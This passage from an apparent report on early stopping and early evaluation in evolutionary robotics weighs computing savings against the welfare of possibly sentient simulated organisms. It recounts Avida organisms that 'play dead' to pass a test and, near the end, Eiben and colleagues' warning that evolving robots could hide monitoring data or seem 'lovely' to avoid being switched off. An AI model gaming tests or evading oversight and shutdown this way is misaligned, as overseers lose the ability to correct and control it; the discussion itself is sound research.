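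Suppose a test lasts 1,000 steps, the grace period is 200, and the best robot so far walks at a steady pace. The test stops just after step 200 for a robot that doesn't move, and just after step 400 for one that walks half as fast as the best robot. A robot that walks at least 80% as fast as the best robot finishes the test.

Arza and colleagues tried the rule in five environments:

| Environment | Task | Result |
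|---|---|---|
| Classic control | Balance a pole on a cart, or swing up a pendulum | No effect on the pole. For the pendulum, more than twice as many candidates in the same time |
| *Super Mario* | Get as far right as possible in seven levels | Faster progress on six levels, at least early in the search |
| MuJoCo, a physics simulator | Walk, hop, swim or balance, in six tasks | Significant gains on two tasks |
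| Exploration | Drive a wheeled robot through two arenas | 40% to 70% more candidates in the same time, but no significant gain in score |
| Evolved creatures | Move right, with both body and controller evolving | About three hours of computing cut to 45 minutes |

The result for evolved creatures is a 75% saving, the most that Arza and colleagues report.

The rule saved no time on the pole-balancing task because a candidate's score is the number of steps it has lasted. Every candidate still running at step 100 has a score of 100, so none can fall behind. In other cases, bad runs were already ending early. One *Super Mario* level has so many enemies that poor players die quickly, and two of the walking tasks stop when the robot falls. When Arza and colleagues let the robots' runs continue after a fall, their method saved a lot of time on those tasks too.

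A short grace period saves more time but loses more good candidates. With no grace period, the search usually did worse than without early stopping. Arza and colleagues recommend a grace period of 20% of the full test, which kept the best candidate more than 80% of the time on most tasks. They don't expect the method to work when early scores are misleading, as they can be in a maze where the right path first leads away from the exit.

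Scores that fall over time cause a different problem. In the pendulum task, a candidate loses points at every step, up to 16.27 when the pendulum hangs straight down. Suppose the best candidate loses 5 points a step, and the test lasts 1,000 steps with a grace period of 50. A candidate that does nothing is stopped at step 73 with about −1,190 points, which is higher than the best candidate's final score of −5,000. The program therefore accepts a new best candidate only if it has completed the whole test. But evolution could still favour candidates that are stopped quickly, unless the designer adds enough points at every step to make all scores rise.

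One method of stopping evaluations early never changes which robot wins. The roboticist Josh Bongard gave each robot several subtasks in which it could only lose points, and stopped it once its total fell below the best in its generation, since it could no longer win. The method requires that scores can only fall and that a single winner becomes the parent of the next generation.

Other stopping rules can change what the search selects. The rule supplied with the evolved creatures ended the evaluation of any creature that failed to keep up a minimum speed. It cut the computing time to about 30 minutes, but it also changed the goal from moving as far as possible to moving as fast as possible.

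The rule for ending a training episode can change which bodies look best after training. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, trained controllers for 100 simulated robot bodies to walk on flat ground. In one version, an episode ended when the robot's torso dropped below half its starting height. In another, the episode continued after a fall. They then scored all the controllers the same way. The two rankings of the bodies correlated at only 0.21, whereas chance differences between training runs alone would have left the correlation at about 0.89. Only 10 bodies appeared in both top-20 lists.

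### Stopping a whole run

Some recent methods stop an entire evolutionary run instead of a single candidate. Claret, Gygax and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT*, used ES-HyperNEAT to evolve networks to recognise handwritten digits. With most settings, the networks never did better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. After three of the 17 generations, their program stops the run if the median of the best accuracies from each generation so far is 14% or less.

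On 180 new runs, the rule cut the number of generations by 41.6%. It kept 75 of the 83 runs that would have succeeded and stopped the other eight, which started slowly. Compared with Hyperband, it used 64% fewer generations and its better runs were more accurate on average, but its best result was worse (22.5% against 25%).

The rule failed when Claret and colleagues applied it to 824 runs from late in an earlier search, where most of the hopeless settings were already gone. It would have kept only 31.1% of the successful runs and discarded the best one. Similarly, a stopping rule calibrated at the start of a long simulation could become too strict as the population improves.

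Stopping a run partway prevents the lives of all later generations. In a run of 17 generations with 100 networks each, stopping after the third generation prevents 1,400 networks from existing, but the 300 in the first three generations have already taken the full test.

Estimated suffering could also help determine when a successful run should end. *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) describes a rule that stops a run when the predicted improvement from one more generation doesn't justify the computing it requires. A designer could count the estimated suffering in that generation against running it. The rule would then end the run sooner, though each generation before that point would contain just as many organisms.

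### Shortening a life and preventing one

All the methods that stop individual candidates do so after the candidate has started to act or learn. In racing and Generalized Early Stopping, the candidate's controller is complete from the first step. In successive halving, the candidate may still be learning, but its network is already running. If the candidate is sentient, stopping it shortens its life rather than preventing it.

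The example with 64 candidates shows the difference. Suppose all of them would be sentient once they start to act, and an early score is good enough to discard 56 of them before then.

| Method | Sentient lives | Units of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Test everyone for 63 units | 64 | 4,032 |
| Successive halving | 64 | 384 |
| Discard 56 early, test the other 8 for 63 units | 8 | 504 |
| Discard 56 early, then halve the other 8 | 8 | 216 |

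Successive halving produces slightly less total experience than early evaluation alone, but eight times as many lives. If the main concern is how long organisms suffer, ordinary early stopping is already quite effective. If the beginning of a life is its worst part, or if dying is painful or bad for the organism, the number of lives matters more. Combining the methods does best on both measures, so a designer doesn't have to decide which matters more.

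Early stopping can also increase the number of lives, because engineers usually use the time they save to test more candidates. The minimum-speed rule let the program test between 10 and 100 times as many evolved creatures in the same time. If those creatures had been sentient, the total amount of experience would have stayed about the same, but many more of them would have lived and died. To reduce suffering, a designer has to leave some of the saved computing time unused.

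### Moving the checkpoints into development

Early stopping prevents lives only if its checkpoints come during the organism's development, before it passes the sentience gate. Suppose organisms grow for 100 steps and the gate allows growth up to step 40. A program that starts with 64 candidates could discard half of those remaining at steps 10, 20 and 40, and let the last eight mature. Growing the candidates up to the gate would take 1,280 steps in total.

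Those first two cuts save computing but no suffering, so a designer who only wants to prevent suffering has no reason to discard anything before the gate. Growing all 64 to step 40 and making a single cut there would be more accurate. That takes 2,560 growth steps, but it gives slow developers the most time and the designer the most information possible.

Successive halving compares candidates at every checkpoint on the task they will face at the end. An embryo can't walk, so it can't be scored on walking distance. The designer also has to choose a different score for the early checkpoints, such as the embryo's body proportions or a prediction from a model fitted to earlier organisms.

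The program can pause each embryo just before its own gate and compare the embryos there. A fixed step number would be a poor checkpoint because organisms can reach the gate at different ages. Qiu and colleagues had a similar problem with a cutoff set at a fixed fraction of body height. At their default setting of 20%, the 28 shortest bodies could lie flat on the floor without triggering the rule, because their torsos were still above the cutoff.

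Racing could help if growth is partly random. The program could grow several embryos from each genome, stop them all before the gate, and race the genomes on their average early scores. None of these embryos would feel anything, so the only downside would be the extra computing. But a race makes the early score more precise without making it better at predicting the adult.

Waiting longer before the first cut usually protects candidates that start slowly, but this only works up to the gate. In the earlier example, the curves crossed at unit 13. If two embryos' scores would cross only after the gate, no schedule of early checks can keep the better one from being cut. The designer has to accept losing some better candidates this way or let more candidates mature.

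## How well early traits predict mature fitness

An early cut loses fewer good candidates when early scores predict mature fitness well. The best measurements of this come from simulated robots, because researchers can train a robot for as long as they like and then check how it ranked early on. But most of these robots have a working controller from the start, so "early" usually means early in learning. Researchers know much less about the stages before a robot has a working controller.

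### Training every body in a small design space

Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, trained controllers for all 1,305,840 possible bodies of a soft robot that fits in a three-by-three grid. Each square (a voxel) can be empty, rigid, soft or one of two kinds of muscle, and a body needs at least three muscles. The robot has to cross flat ground within 500 time steps. It scores −5 if it never moves, about 1 if it arrives at the last moment, and more if it arrives sooner.

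For each body, the researchers evolved small neural networks for 300 generations of 20 networks each, and took the best final score as an estimate of what the body could do. They then compared the ranking of the bodies after each generation with the final ranking. "Early" here means the first generations of training, when the robot already has its adult body and a network that senses and acts, so a sentience gate would already have stopped it.

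Across all bodies, early rankings partly predicted the final ranking. Mertan and Cheney then repeated the comparison for only the best 50%, 5% and 1% of bodies by final score. The correlation weakened as they narrowed the group, until it stayed around zero for the first part of training, when using early rankings to choose among the best bodies would have been no better than choosing at random.

Part of this drop occurs because the best bodies differ less in their final scores than the full set does. If early and final scores followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.8 across all bodies, the correlation would be about 0.63 within the best half, 0.44 within the best 5% and 0.38 within the best 1%. The correlation within the best 1% would be close to zero only if the overall correlation were about 0.2 or less.

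The real scores don't follow a bell curve, though, because a large group of bodies hardly moved even after training and scored below −4.4, while the rest averaged about −3. As with zero-cost proxies, separating the bodies that hardly moved from the rest presumably raises the overall correlation without helping to rank the good ones.

Errors in the final scores may partly explain why the correlation was not stronger. The ranking of the best bodies was still changing after 300 generations. In later, longer runs, Mertan and Cheney found better controllers for 94,201 of the bodies, and the highest score of any body rose from 2.35 to 5.87.

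### Good bodies with the wrong controllers

In those longer runs, Mertan and Cheney used three algorithms to evolve bodies and controllers together, for 10,000 generations in each of 100 runs. They counted a run as near-optimal if it found a body in the top 30% of the range of scores, which only 308 bodies reach.

| Algorithm | How it keeps variety | Near-optimal runs | Runs that ended one voxel away from a better body |
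|---|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | Spares candidates that have had less time to improve | 17 | 78 |
| MAP-Elites | Keeps the best robot for each number of muscle and passive voxels | 22 | 38 |
| Morphological innovation protection | Spares robots whose bodies have recently changed | 13 | 57 |

The programs often produced better bodies but discarded them, because each new body inherited a controller that had evolved for its parent's body. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a mutation that lengthens a robot's legs. Longer legs could make the robot faster, but its controller pushes just hard enough to swing the shorter ones. The robot fails to walk properly and the program discards it, although a small adjustment to the controller might have made it better than its parent.

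Cheney and colleagues therefore invented the protection in the last row of the table. Their program records how many generations have passed since each robot's body last changed. It removes a robot only if another one performs better and has had less time to adapt to its body. In 30 runs of 5,000 generations, the best robots travelled 32.0 voxel lengths on average with this protection and 21.7 without it. With protection, new bodies that started out worse than their parents later overtook them about 77 times per run, which means the early ranking was wrong in those cases. Without protection, this happened 1.4 times per run.

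Protection did not solve the problem in the small design space, where it produced the fewest near-optimal runs, although it also found the best robot. Mertan and Cheney suggest that their version may have worked less well because it protected a robot after every one-voxel change, whereas the original could require a larger change first. For welfare purposes, protection also does the opposite of early evaluation, because it keeps low-scoring robots alive longer.

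To check whether the space of bodies was hard to search, Mertan and Cheney ran the first algorithm again but gave it each body's final score. This time it consistently found near-optimal bodies, and it tried only about 10,000 new bodies per run instead of about 100,000. An accurate early score would therefore be very useful, but producing each of these final scores had taken thousands of tests of a moving robot.

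Even a perfect understanding of an organism's body might not be enough to predict its mature fitness. For two of the five best bodies, training a controller from scratch had less than a 1% chance of matching the controller that had evolved with the body. The evolved controllers seem to have benefited from practice in a series of ancestral bodies, so two organisms with identical bodies could differ in mature fitness because of their ancestry. A score based on the body alone could not reflect that difference, though one based on the whole genome might.

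### Learning speed and final performance

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, separate how fast a robot learns from how well it eventually performs. They describe its learning curve, apart from random noise, as

f = A × tanh(αC / C*)

Here f is performance after C rounds of training, and C* is the number of rounds after which learning is complete (3,000 in their experiments). A is the ceiling, which they call true potential, and α is the learning speed. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

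Suppose one body has a ceiling of 7 and a speed of 6, and another has a ceiling of 10 and a speed of 2. After 1,000 rounds, the usual length of training in earlier studies, the first leads by 6.7 to 5.8. After 2,000 rounds, the second leads by 8.7 to 7.0.

Near the start, the curve is almost a straight line, with f ≈ AαC / C*. An early score is therefore proportional to the ceiling (A) multiplied by the speed (α). In the example, this product is 42 for the worse body and 20 for the better one, so the worse body scores about twice as high early on.

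Song and colleagues fitted the formula to 250 robots that had evolved to carry a box. The rank correlation between speed and ceiling was 0.05. These were only the best 5% of the robots from each of five runs, so the result is weak evidence about the correlation in a whole population.

Early scores can still be useful because they partly depend on the ceiling. If ceilings and speeds are unrelated and their logarithms have equal standard deviations, the logarithm of an early score correlates with that of the ceiling at about 0.71. The correlation falls to 0.32 if the standard deviation for speed is three times that for the ceiling, and to 0.10 if it is ten times as large.

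This could explain much of what Mertan and Cheney found. The highest fitness a body can reach varies enormously across all bodies, so an early score contains some information about it. It varies little among the best bodies, so ranking them early mostly shows which ones improve fastest.

The same thing seems to happen with rigid robots. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) reports that the best robots after 5 million steps of training were largely different from the best after 15 million. That comparison left out groups of robots that consistently did badly, so it too covered mostly good bodies.

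Short training can change which robot designs evolve. Song and colleagues evolved soft robots on three tasks (carrying a box, pushing a box and crossing a soft bridge), training each robot for between 200 and 3,000 rounds. On the carrying task, training for 1,000 rounds or fewer significantly underestimated what the robots could do, while 2,000 rounds did not. Populations with shorter training consisted increasingly of fast learners and had less variety among their good designs. Song and colleagues think this explains the morphological Baldwin effect, an earlier finding that evolution favours bodies that learn quickly.

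Their remedy, AdaControl, adjusts the length of training in each generation:

1. Train every robot for 500 rounds.
2. Provisionally choose the survivors.
3. Estimate every robot's learning speed from its curve so far, and divide the survivors' average speed by the whole population's.
4. If the result is above 1.1, train every robot for another 100 rounds and return to step 2. Stop at 2,000 rounds in any case.

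On average, AdaControl used 1,064 rounds per robot for carrying, 610 for pushing and 584 for the bridge. This was 65% to 81% less training than giving every robot 3,000 rounds, and the robots it found were about as good. A limit stricter than 1.1 took more training without making the designs much more varied, and on two tasks it made them less varied.

AdaControl, like other forms of early stopping, would shorten lives but not prevent any. A designer could still use a similar check on embryos. If the embryos that survive an early cut consistently grow faster than the whole population, the score used to select them may favor quick growth over adult quality.

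### How much learning a useful test needs

Longer training gives a fairer ranking, but a search can sometimes do well without it. In *More complex environments may be required to discover benefits of lifetime learning*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2024) evolved robots built from simple modules and gave each robot 1, 30 or 50 attempts to find good controller settings. With one attempt, the settings were random and the robot's score came from a single 30-second trial.

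For the same number of bodies, more attempts per body gave better results. For the same total number of trials, the three budgets of attempts per body gave about equal results on flat ground, but on a hilly course the robots with 30 or 50 attempts each were significantly better after 100,000 trials. The comparison is based on only five runs of each version, but it suggests that a single clumsy trial may be a good enough guide to a body when the task is easy.

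Giving each robot more time to learn would also mean testing far fewer robots for the same number of trials. A search with 100,000 trials tests 100,000 robots if each gets one attempt, but only about 3,300 if each gets 30.

In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) first measured how quickly robots improved on rough ground and found that they reached about half of their potential, on average, after 30 attempts. The researchers then compared evolution with learning, where each robot had 30 attempts, to evolution without learning, where each had one. Both ran for 166 generations. When the best robots could survive from one generation to the next, the final scores were 12.77 with learning and 8.81 without it.

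At the very end, they gave 500 attempts to each robot that had evolved without learning. The score rose from 8.81 to 11.10, which closed more than half the gap. This approach took roughly 130,000 trials, compared with about a million for learning in every generation. Many of the bodies that the program had selected on single trials were therefore capable of much better performance.

This result is fairly encouraging for early scores, with some reservations. The controllers had only two adjustable settings for each joint or symmetrical pair of joints, so there was little to learn. The robots also inherited their settings, so a single trial reflected many generations of adjustment. When each generation completely replaced the previous one, learning at the end helped much less, raising the score from 8.75 to 9.67, compared with 11.81 for learning throughout.

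### Moving a body without a brain

All these robots could sense, or at least act, before anyone scored them. No published study seems to have scored simulated embryos before they had neurons and then compared the scores with their fitness as adults.

Some recent programs could provide data on how well early traits predict mature fitness. *The Cost of Becoming* (2026) describes robots whose controllers develop through a series of intermediate states, but the program tests only the finished controller. The program in *Machine Zygote* (2026) measures newborns' speed, gait and other traits after development ends and before any learning. These measurements come earlier than those in the studies of learning, but the controller is already running by then.

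The closest thing to a pre-neural score is a test that moves a body from outside. In *PĀŅINI*, Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026) drive all the joints of a simulated robot with a fixed rhythm, using no sensors or learned controller, and measure how far it travels. When they trained controllers for 31 of the bodies, the rank correlation between the test scores and the trained controllers' scores was 0.355, and they conclude that the test is "at best a weak predictor". With so few bodies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

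If the correlation of 0.355 is right and the scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth on the rhythm test would average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean after training. If the test predicted trained performance perfectly, they would average 1.75. Debnath and Roy Choudhury also screened bodies with simple geometric rules, such as minimum ground clearance and a mass limit. These rules did not reliably predict which bodies would fail in the simulator, so designers should be careful about using such rules as viability filters.

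Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution*, had earlier ranked bodies by their response to random commands. Their score approximates the mutual information between the commands, A, and the place where the body ends up, S:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H measures uncertainty. A body scores well if it can reach many places and each command reliably takes it to a particular one. With four equally likely commands, the score is 2 bits if each one always leads to its own distinct place. The score is 0 if they all lead to the same place, or if the body ends up somewhere random regardless of the command.

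To see whether the ranking meant anything, Hejna and colleagues ranked one large population, trained the top bodies, and compared them with bodies chosen at random. Higher numbers are better:

| Environment | Top-ranked bodies after training | Random bodies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and jumping in two dimensions | 467 | 330 |
| Walking in three dimensions | 348 | 302 |
| Reaching with an arm | 8 | −41 |
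| Pushing boxes with an arm | −313 | −449 |
| Running with a cheetah-like body | 955 | 975 |

The ranking helped in the first four environments. In the last one, all the bodies were variations on one good design with the same limbs. The difference there is small enough to be chance, but it fits the pattern in the other studies, where an early score is more useful for avoiding bad bodies than for choosing among good ones.

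A designer who builds bodies before nervous systems could run either of these tests before adding any neurons. The tests are the most direct evidence on body-first evaluation, and they suggest it would do better than chance, though perhaps not by much. The closest evidence on scoring a nervous system's wiring comes from zero-cost proxies.

A fixed test movement could also favour bodies that suit it. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) describes a related problem that arose when researchers gave every new body the same pretrained controller. The robots improved rapidly, but the population narrowed to slight variants of the designs most compatible with that controller. A body that needs an unusual gait might do badly in Debnath and Roy Choudhury's test for the same reason.

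### When an embryo looks worse than it is

*Role of Morphogenetic Competency on Evolution* (2023) simulates embryos without nervous systems, although its adults don't have them either. Each embryo is a row of cells, each with a number, and an adult's fitness depends on how close the numbers are to ascending order. In some embryos, the cells can sense their neighbours and move before adulthood. A gene determines how many moves they can make.

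If each move swaps two neighbouring cells, an embryo that begins as 2, 1, 3, 4 needs one move to reach the perfect order, 1, 2, 3, 4, and one that begins as 4, 3, 2, 1 needs six. If both can make six moves, both become perfect adults, so scoring them only on their starting order would wrongly reject the second. A better evaluation would consider the starting order and the gene for movement together.

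Embryos may all look much the same. *Evolvable Soma Theory of Ageing* (2025) reports that early steps of simulated development can become "almost frozen", because changing them disrupts the later steps that build on them. In such a population, examining the embryos would reveal few differences to select on.

A juvenile form can be worse at the adult task and still lead to a better adult. In *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020), some robots began with muscles at half their adult size. None of the starting forms tested was better at the task than the adult form, but after 100 runs the robots that started with immature muscles were fitter on average than those that had adult muscles throughout. Their bodies matured over the generations of a run instead of within each robot's life, so the result is only indirect evidence about embryos. It is still a reason not to judge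 a juvenile by its performance on an adult task.

### Juvenile traits in animals and plants

Biologists can compare early traits with lifetime success by following marked animals in the wild. They have found some useful predictors, but a trait that predicts one part of fitness may not predict another.

*Seychelles warblers with silver spoons* reports that heavier juveniles were more likely to survive each year throughout their lives, but did not reproduce more in a given year. *Live long and prosper* reports almost the reverse pattern in banded mongooses. Females that received more care as pups had more surviving offspring over their lifetimes, as did females that were heavier at one year old. The females that received more care produced offspring at a higher rate but did not live longer.

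Other early advantages have no measurable effect on mature fitness. *No evidence of early life resource pulse effects on age‐specific variation* reports that the food supply at birth made no detectable difference to the later survival or reproduction of female Siberian flying squirrels.

A trait can also matter at one age and hardly at all at another. According to *Age-related effects of body mass on fertility and litter size*, the heaviest yearling roe deer had the potential for 50% more offspring than the lightest yearlings. Among females aged eight or more, the difference was only 4%. The study compares weight and fertility at the same age, so it doesn't test whether early weight predicts later fertility. Still, a score based on weight could predict a deer's first litter much better than her later ones.

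*Phenotypic selection on ponderosa pine seed and seedling traits in the field*, the closest match to the robot studies, reports that seedlings from families with denser seeds were more likely to survive. Among seedlings that survived the first year, seed density no longer had a detectable effect on survival or height, so it predicted early deaths but not how well the remaining seedlings did.

These studies don't measure exactly what a designer needs to know. A young warbler or mongoose already has a working brain by the time researchers weigh it, so the measurement comes too late for early evaluation. A heavy chick may also owe its weight to good territory or attentive parents, in which case the environment would explain part of the correlation between early weight and adult success.

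A trait of a single cell, measured before fertilisation, can provide some information about an adult months later. In *Selection for longer lived sperm within ejaculate reduces reproductive ageing in offspring*, Alavioon, Cabrera Garcia and colleagues (2019) selected longer-lived zebrafish sperm. In earlier experiments, offspring from such sperm had done better on several traits early in life. Alavioon and colleagues found that the offspring's reproduction also declined less with age.

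### The selection arena

Many parents also produce far more embryos than they raise. The biologist Stephen Stearns offered an explanation in *The selection-arena hypothesis* (1987). He assumed that embryos take little to produce, that parents keep investing in them after conception, that embryos differ in fitness, and that the mother can detect some of those differences early. If all four assumptions hold, a parent does best by conceiving more embryos than it will raise, abandoning the less promising ones and spending its effort on the rest.

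Simulated evolution easily meets the first three assumptions, because copying a genome takes almost no computation, growing and testing an organism takes a lot, and mutation makes the candidates differ. The fourth assumption, that early signs predict mature fitness, is roughly the second premise of the argument for early evaluation. The hypothesis explains when discarding candidates early would be worthwhile, but it assumes this premise and doesn't support it.

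Stearns applied the hypothesis to many cases. Pronghorn antelopes and plains viscachas, a South American rodent, release more eggs than they could raise. Many plants abort some of their fruit, and Stearns suggests that the hypothesis may explain some recurrent miscarriages in humans. Other possible cases, such as cannibalism in sharks and mice, would be poor models for early evaluation because the victims may already be able to feel.

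Parents might produce extra young as insurance against an unpredictable food supply, and then lose some when food runs short, so surplus embryos don't prove that parents choose the best ones. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2014) point out in *Selection occurs within linear fruit and during the early stages of reproduction* that an ovule's position in a black locust pod affects its chance of maturing. An embryo may therefore fail because of its position rather than a defect.

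Botanists can test whether plants thin their fruit selectively by removing flowers or young fruit at random from some plants and comparing the remaining fruit with fruit from plants that thinned naturally. *No Effect of Selective Maturation on Fruit Traits for a Bird-Dispersed Species* reports that such experiments have confirmed selection in some plants, but it found no effect on the fruit traits of red elderberry.

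A designer could run the same test in a simulation by removing 900 of 1,000 candidates by early score in one population and 900 at random in another. If the survivors were equally fit, the early score would be useless for predicting mature fitness. The random group would bring 100 more organisms to maturity, so the designer should run the test sparingly.

Human pregnancy seems to involve some early selection. *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology* cites a miscarriage rate of 10% to 20% as a sign of considerable selection in early development. Many of the miscarried embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, a severe fault that is comparatively easy to detect. *Natural selection in utero induced by mass layoffs* describes a theory that also covers less extreme cases. On this theory, a pregnancy continues only if some signal of the fetus's fitness passes a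 threshold, which the mother's body raises in stressful times. If that is right, the pass mark for an early score could vary with the conditions a candidate will face.

The ability to discard young can encourage overproduction. Burying beetles normally lay more eggs than they can raise and eat some of the surplus larvae. When experimenters prevented this cannibalism, the beetles evolved to lay fewer eggs, according to *Experimental evolution of a more restrained clutch size*. Engineers with an early test that takes little computation would probably generate more candidates too. The extra candidates would do no harm if all those discarded could not yet feel and the number allowed to mature stayed the same.

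### Fitness that depends on other adults

Some traits, such as a preference for healthy mates or an instinct to feed offspring, have no effect until an organism is adult. Two embryos might look identical even though one will become an excellent parent and the other will abandon its young. The difference would show up mostly in how well their offspring do, as with the banded mongooses whose early care affected their later success.

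Juvenile performance may also matter little while adults provide care. Cheney and colleagues write that evolution may not strongly favour human infants who can move quickly, because their parents carry and protect them. A simulation that scored infants on running speed would then select for a trait that makes little difference to their survival.

Contests raise a further problem, because an organism's success depends on its rivals. *Determinants and long‐term costs of early reproduction in males* describes how biologists expected young bighorn rams to fare against the older males that guard the ewes. They expected heavy young rams to father more lambs than light ones. They also expected a young ram to do better if many of the other males were young, and worse if there were few females or the population was crowded. Examining the ram as an embryo could not reveal the ages of the other males,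 the number of females or how crowded the population would be.

Body size doesn't always predict reproductive success. *Dominance rank but not body size influences female reproductive success* reports this finding in mountain gorillas. A female's rank depends on the other members of her group, so it can change when the group does.

The sex ratio is a simple example of how much an organism's fitness can depend on other adults. Suppose 100 females and 20 males breed, and each offspring has one mother and one father. The average male then has five times as many offspring as the average female. If there are 20 females and 100 males, the average female has five times as many as the average male. The same male embryo could therefore have high or low expected fitness depending on how many males and females grow up with him.

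Such influences limit the predictive correlation, r, just as low heritability does in cattle. If unpredictable encounters with other adults account for 75% of the variation in mature fitness, r cannot exceed 0.5, even if the early score captures everything about the organism itself. A designer could improve the prediction by also using population data such as the current sex ratio, but the population may change before the embryo matures.

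Engineers can avoid most of this by testing each organism alone on a fixed task, but researchers studying natural selection can't, because competition and mate choice are part of what they study. Discarding embryos early would also change the competition in a shared world. If a program removes 900 of 1,000 embryos, the remaining 100 grow up with fewer rivals, fewer potential mates and more food each. An embryo that would have done badly in the full population may do well in the smaller one, so researchers can't use mature fitness in the full population to judge which embryos the program should have kept.

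## How organisms evolve to pass an early test

An early score that predicts mature fitness well in the first generation may predict it badly a hundred generations later. Genome scores become less accurate as new mutations appear, though fresh records can correct for that. But selecting on a score also favours every inherited trait that raises it, including traits that have no effect on mature fitness or reduce it.

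Under early evaluation, a genome is passed on only if its embryo passes the early test and its adult then does well enough to become a parent. Suppose a typical candidate has a 10% chance of passing, and a mutation doubles that chance but makes the adult a third less likely to become a parent. Carriers have 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 times as many offspring as other candidates, so the mutation spreads. Once every candidate has it, each again has a 10% chance of passing, because the program still keeps only 100 of 1,000. The mutation has then made the adults worse without making the early test work any better.

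Because organisms must also breed as adults, a mutation that doubles the chance of passing the early test can't spread if it more than halves the adult's chance of breeding. A program that chose parents by early score alone would not have this limit.

Evolution often raises a score in ways the designer didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes many examples. When Karl Sims, who created the 1994 virtual creatures, first tried to breed walkers, he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed easily by falling over. He had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

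### Playing dead in Avida

The case closest to early evaluation comes from Avida, a program whose organisms are short pieces of code that copy themselves. Organisms that perform certain calculations on the numbers they receive run faster, so they copy themselves sooner. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and needed to keep their copying speed from improving. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant joined the population.

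Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise, which should have been impossible. Ofria eventually found that he had been giving the organisms the same numbers in every test. They had evolved a strategy that he summed up to the magazine Discover (2005) as "Let's play dead": their code halted when it received those numbers, so in the test they seemed not to copy themselves at all.

Ofria then drew the test numbers at random, from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because some organisms now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster than its parent. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have outpaced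 its ancestors.

Ofria's test rejected the best organisms instead of the worst, but under either kind of test, an organism gains if it scores one way in the test and performs another way afterwards. An embryo without a working nervous system can't respond to signs of a test, but it doesn't need to, because the test always comes at the same point in its development. A mutation could give embryos the proportions that the score rewards, and later growth could change those proportions.

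Ofria noticed the problem because he was also measuring the organisms outside the test. Similarly, a designer who uses early evaluation can look for early scores that keep rising while the survivors' mature fitness stays level, which requires no additional lives. Ofria's solution is harder to apply to early evaluation because it relied on how organisms performed in the main environment, and measuring that would mean growing them to adulthood.

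Some weeds have similarly evolved to resemble crops, because farmers who weed by hand pull up whatever looks different. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives the examples of barnyard grass that mimics rice, and of false flax, which matures at about the same time as flax and has seeds of a similar size.

Bacteria can evolve to outlast a test of fixed length. *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations* (Camacho Mateu, Sireci and Muñoz, 2021) describes an experiment with an antibiotic that kills cells when they try to divide. Researchers exposed *E. coli* to it for three, five or eight hours in every 23-hour cycle. After about ten cycles, the bacteria in each group stayed dormant, on average, for roughly as long as their exposure lasted.

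### Safeguards on evolving robots

Some researchers expect the same difficulty with physical robots. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider robots that could reproduce and evolve outside a computer. They suggest building all offspring in a central facility, which could screen "newborn" robots before releasing them. They also point out that people could examine a new genome before building the robot and destroy it if it fails a safety test. This closely resembles early evaluation, but its purpose is to protect humans from robots that multiply out of control or behave dangerously.

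Eiben and colleagues warn that robots could evolve ways around such safeguards. They might stop sharing the data that people use to monitor them, or evolve big eyes and "lovely" sounds that make people reluctant to switch them off. Designers would have to keep adjusting the safeguards, as in an arms race between two species. Eiben and colleagues end by asking whether the robots might deserve some protection, but they base the case on the robots' ability to reproduce and their evolutionary origin, not on sentience.

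### Nervous systems that form sooner

Selecting on an early score can also change when the nervous system forms. Suppose the checkpoint is at step 40 of growth, and neurons first connect at step 50 on average, with a standard deviation of four steps and a heritability of 0.5. At the start, only about six embryos in 1,000 have connected neurons by step 40. If more advanced embryos tend to score better, so that the early score correlates at 0.3 with how soon the neurons connect, then breeding from the best-scoring tenth brings the average forward each generation by

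1.75 × 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.05 steps

After five generations, about 12% of embryos have connected neurons at the checkpoint. After ten, more than half do. These figures assume that the variation stays the same and that selection on adults doesn't counteract this trend. A designer who had confirmed in the first generation that step 40 was safe would now be discarding hundreds of embryos with connected neurons.

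Nobody seems to have tested this on simulated embryos. The nearest evidence concerns learning. More than a century ago, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that behaviour animals first have to learn can gradually become instinctive, because animals that learn it sooner have an advantage. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) report a version of this "Baldwin effect" that works through the body.

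Each run started with 576 simulated bodies. A neural network learned to control each body over 5 million steps, and its reward at the end of training was the body's fitness. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies at random, made a mutated copy of the fittest, trained the copy from scratch and removed the oldest body in the population. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations. There were three runs in each of three environments: flat ground, rough ground, and rough ground with a box to push.

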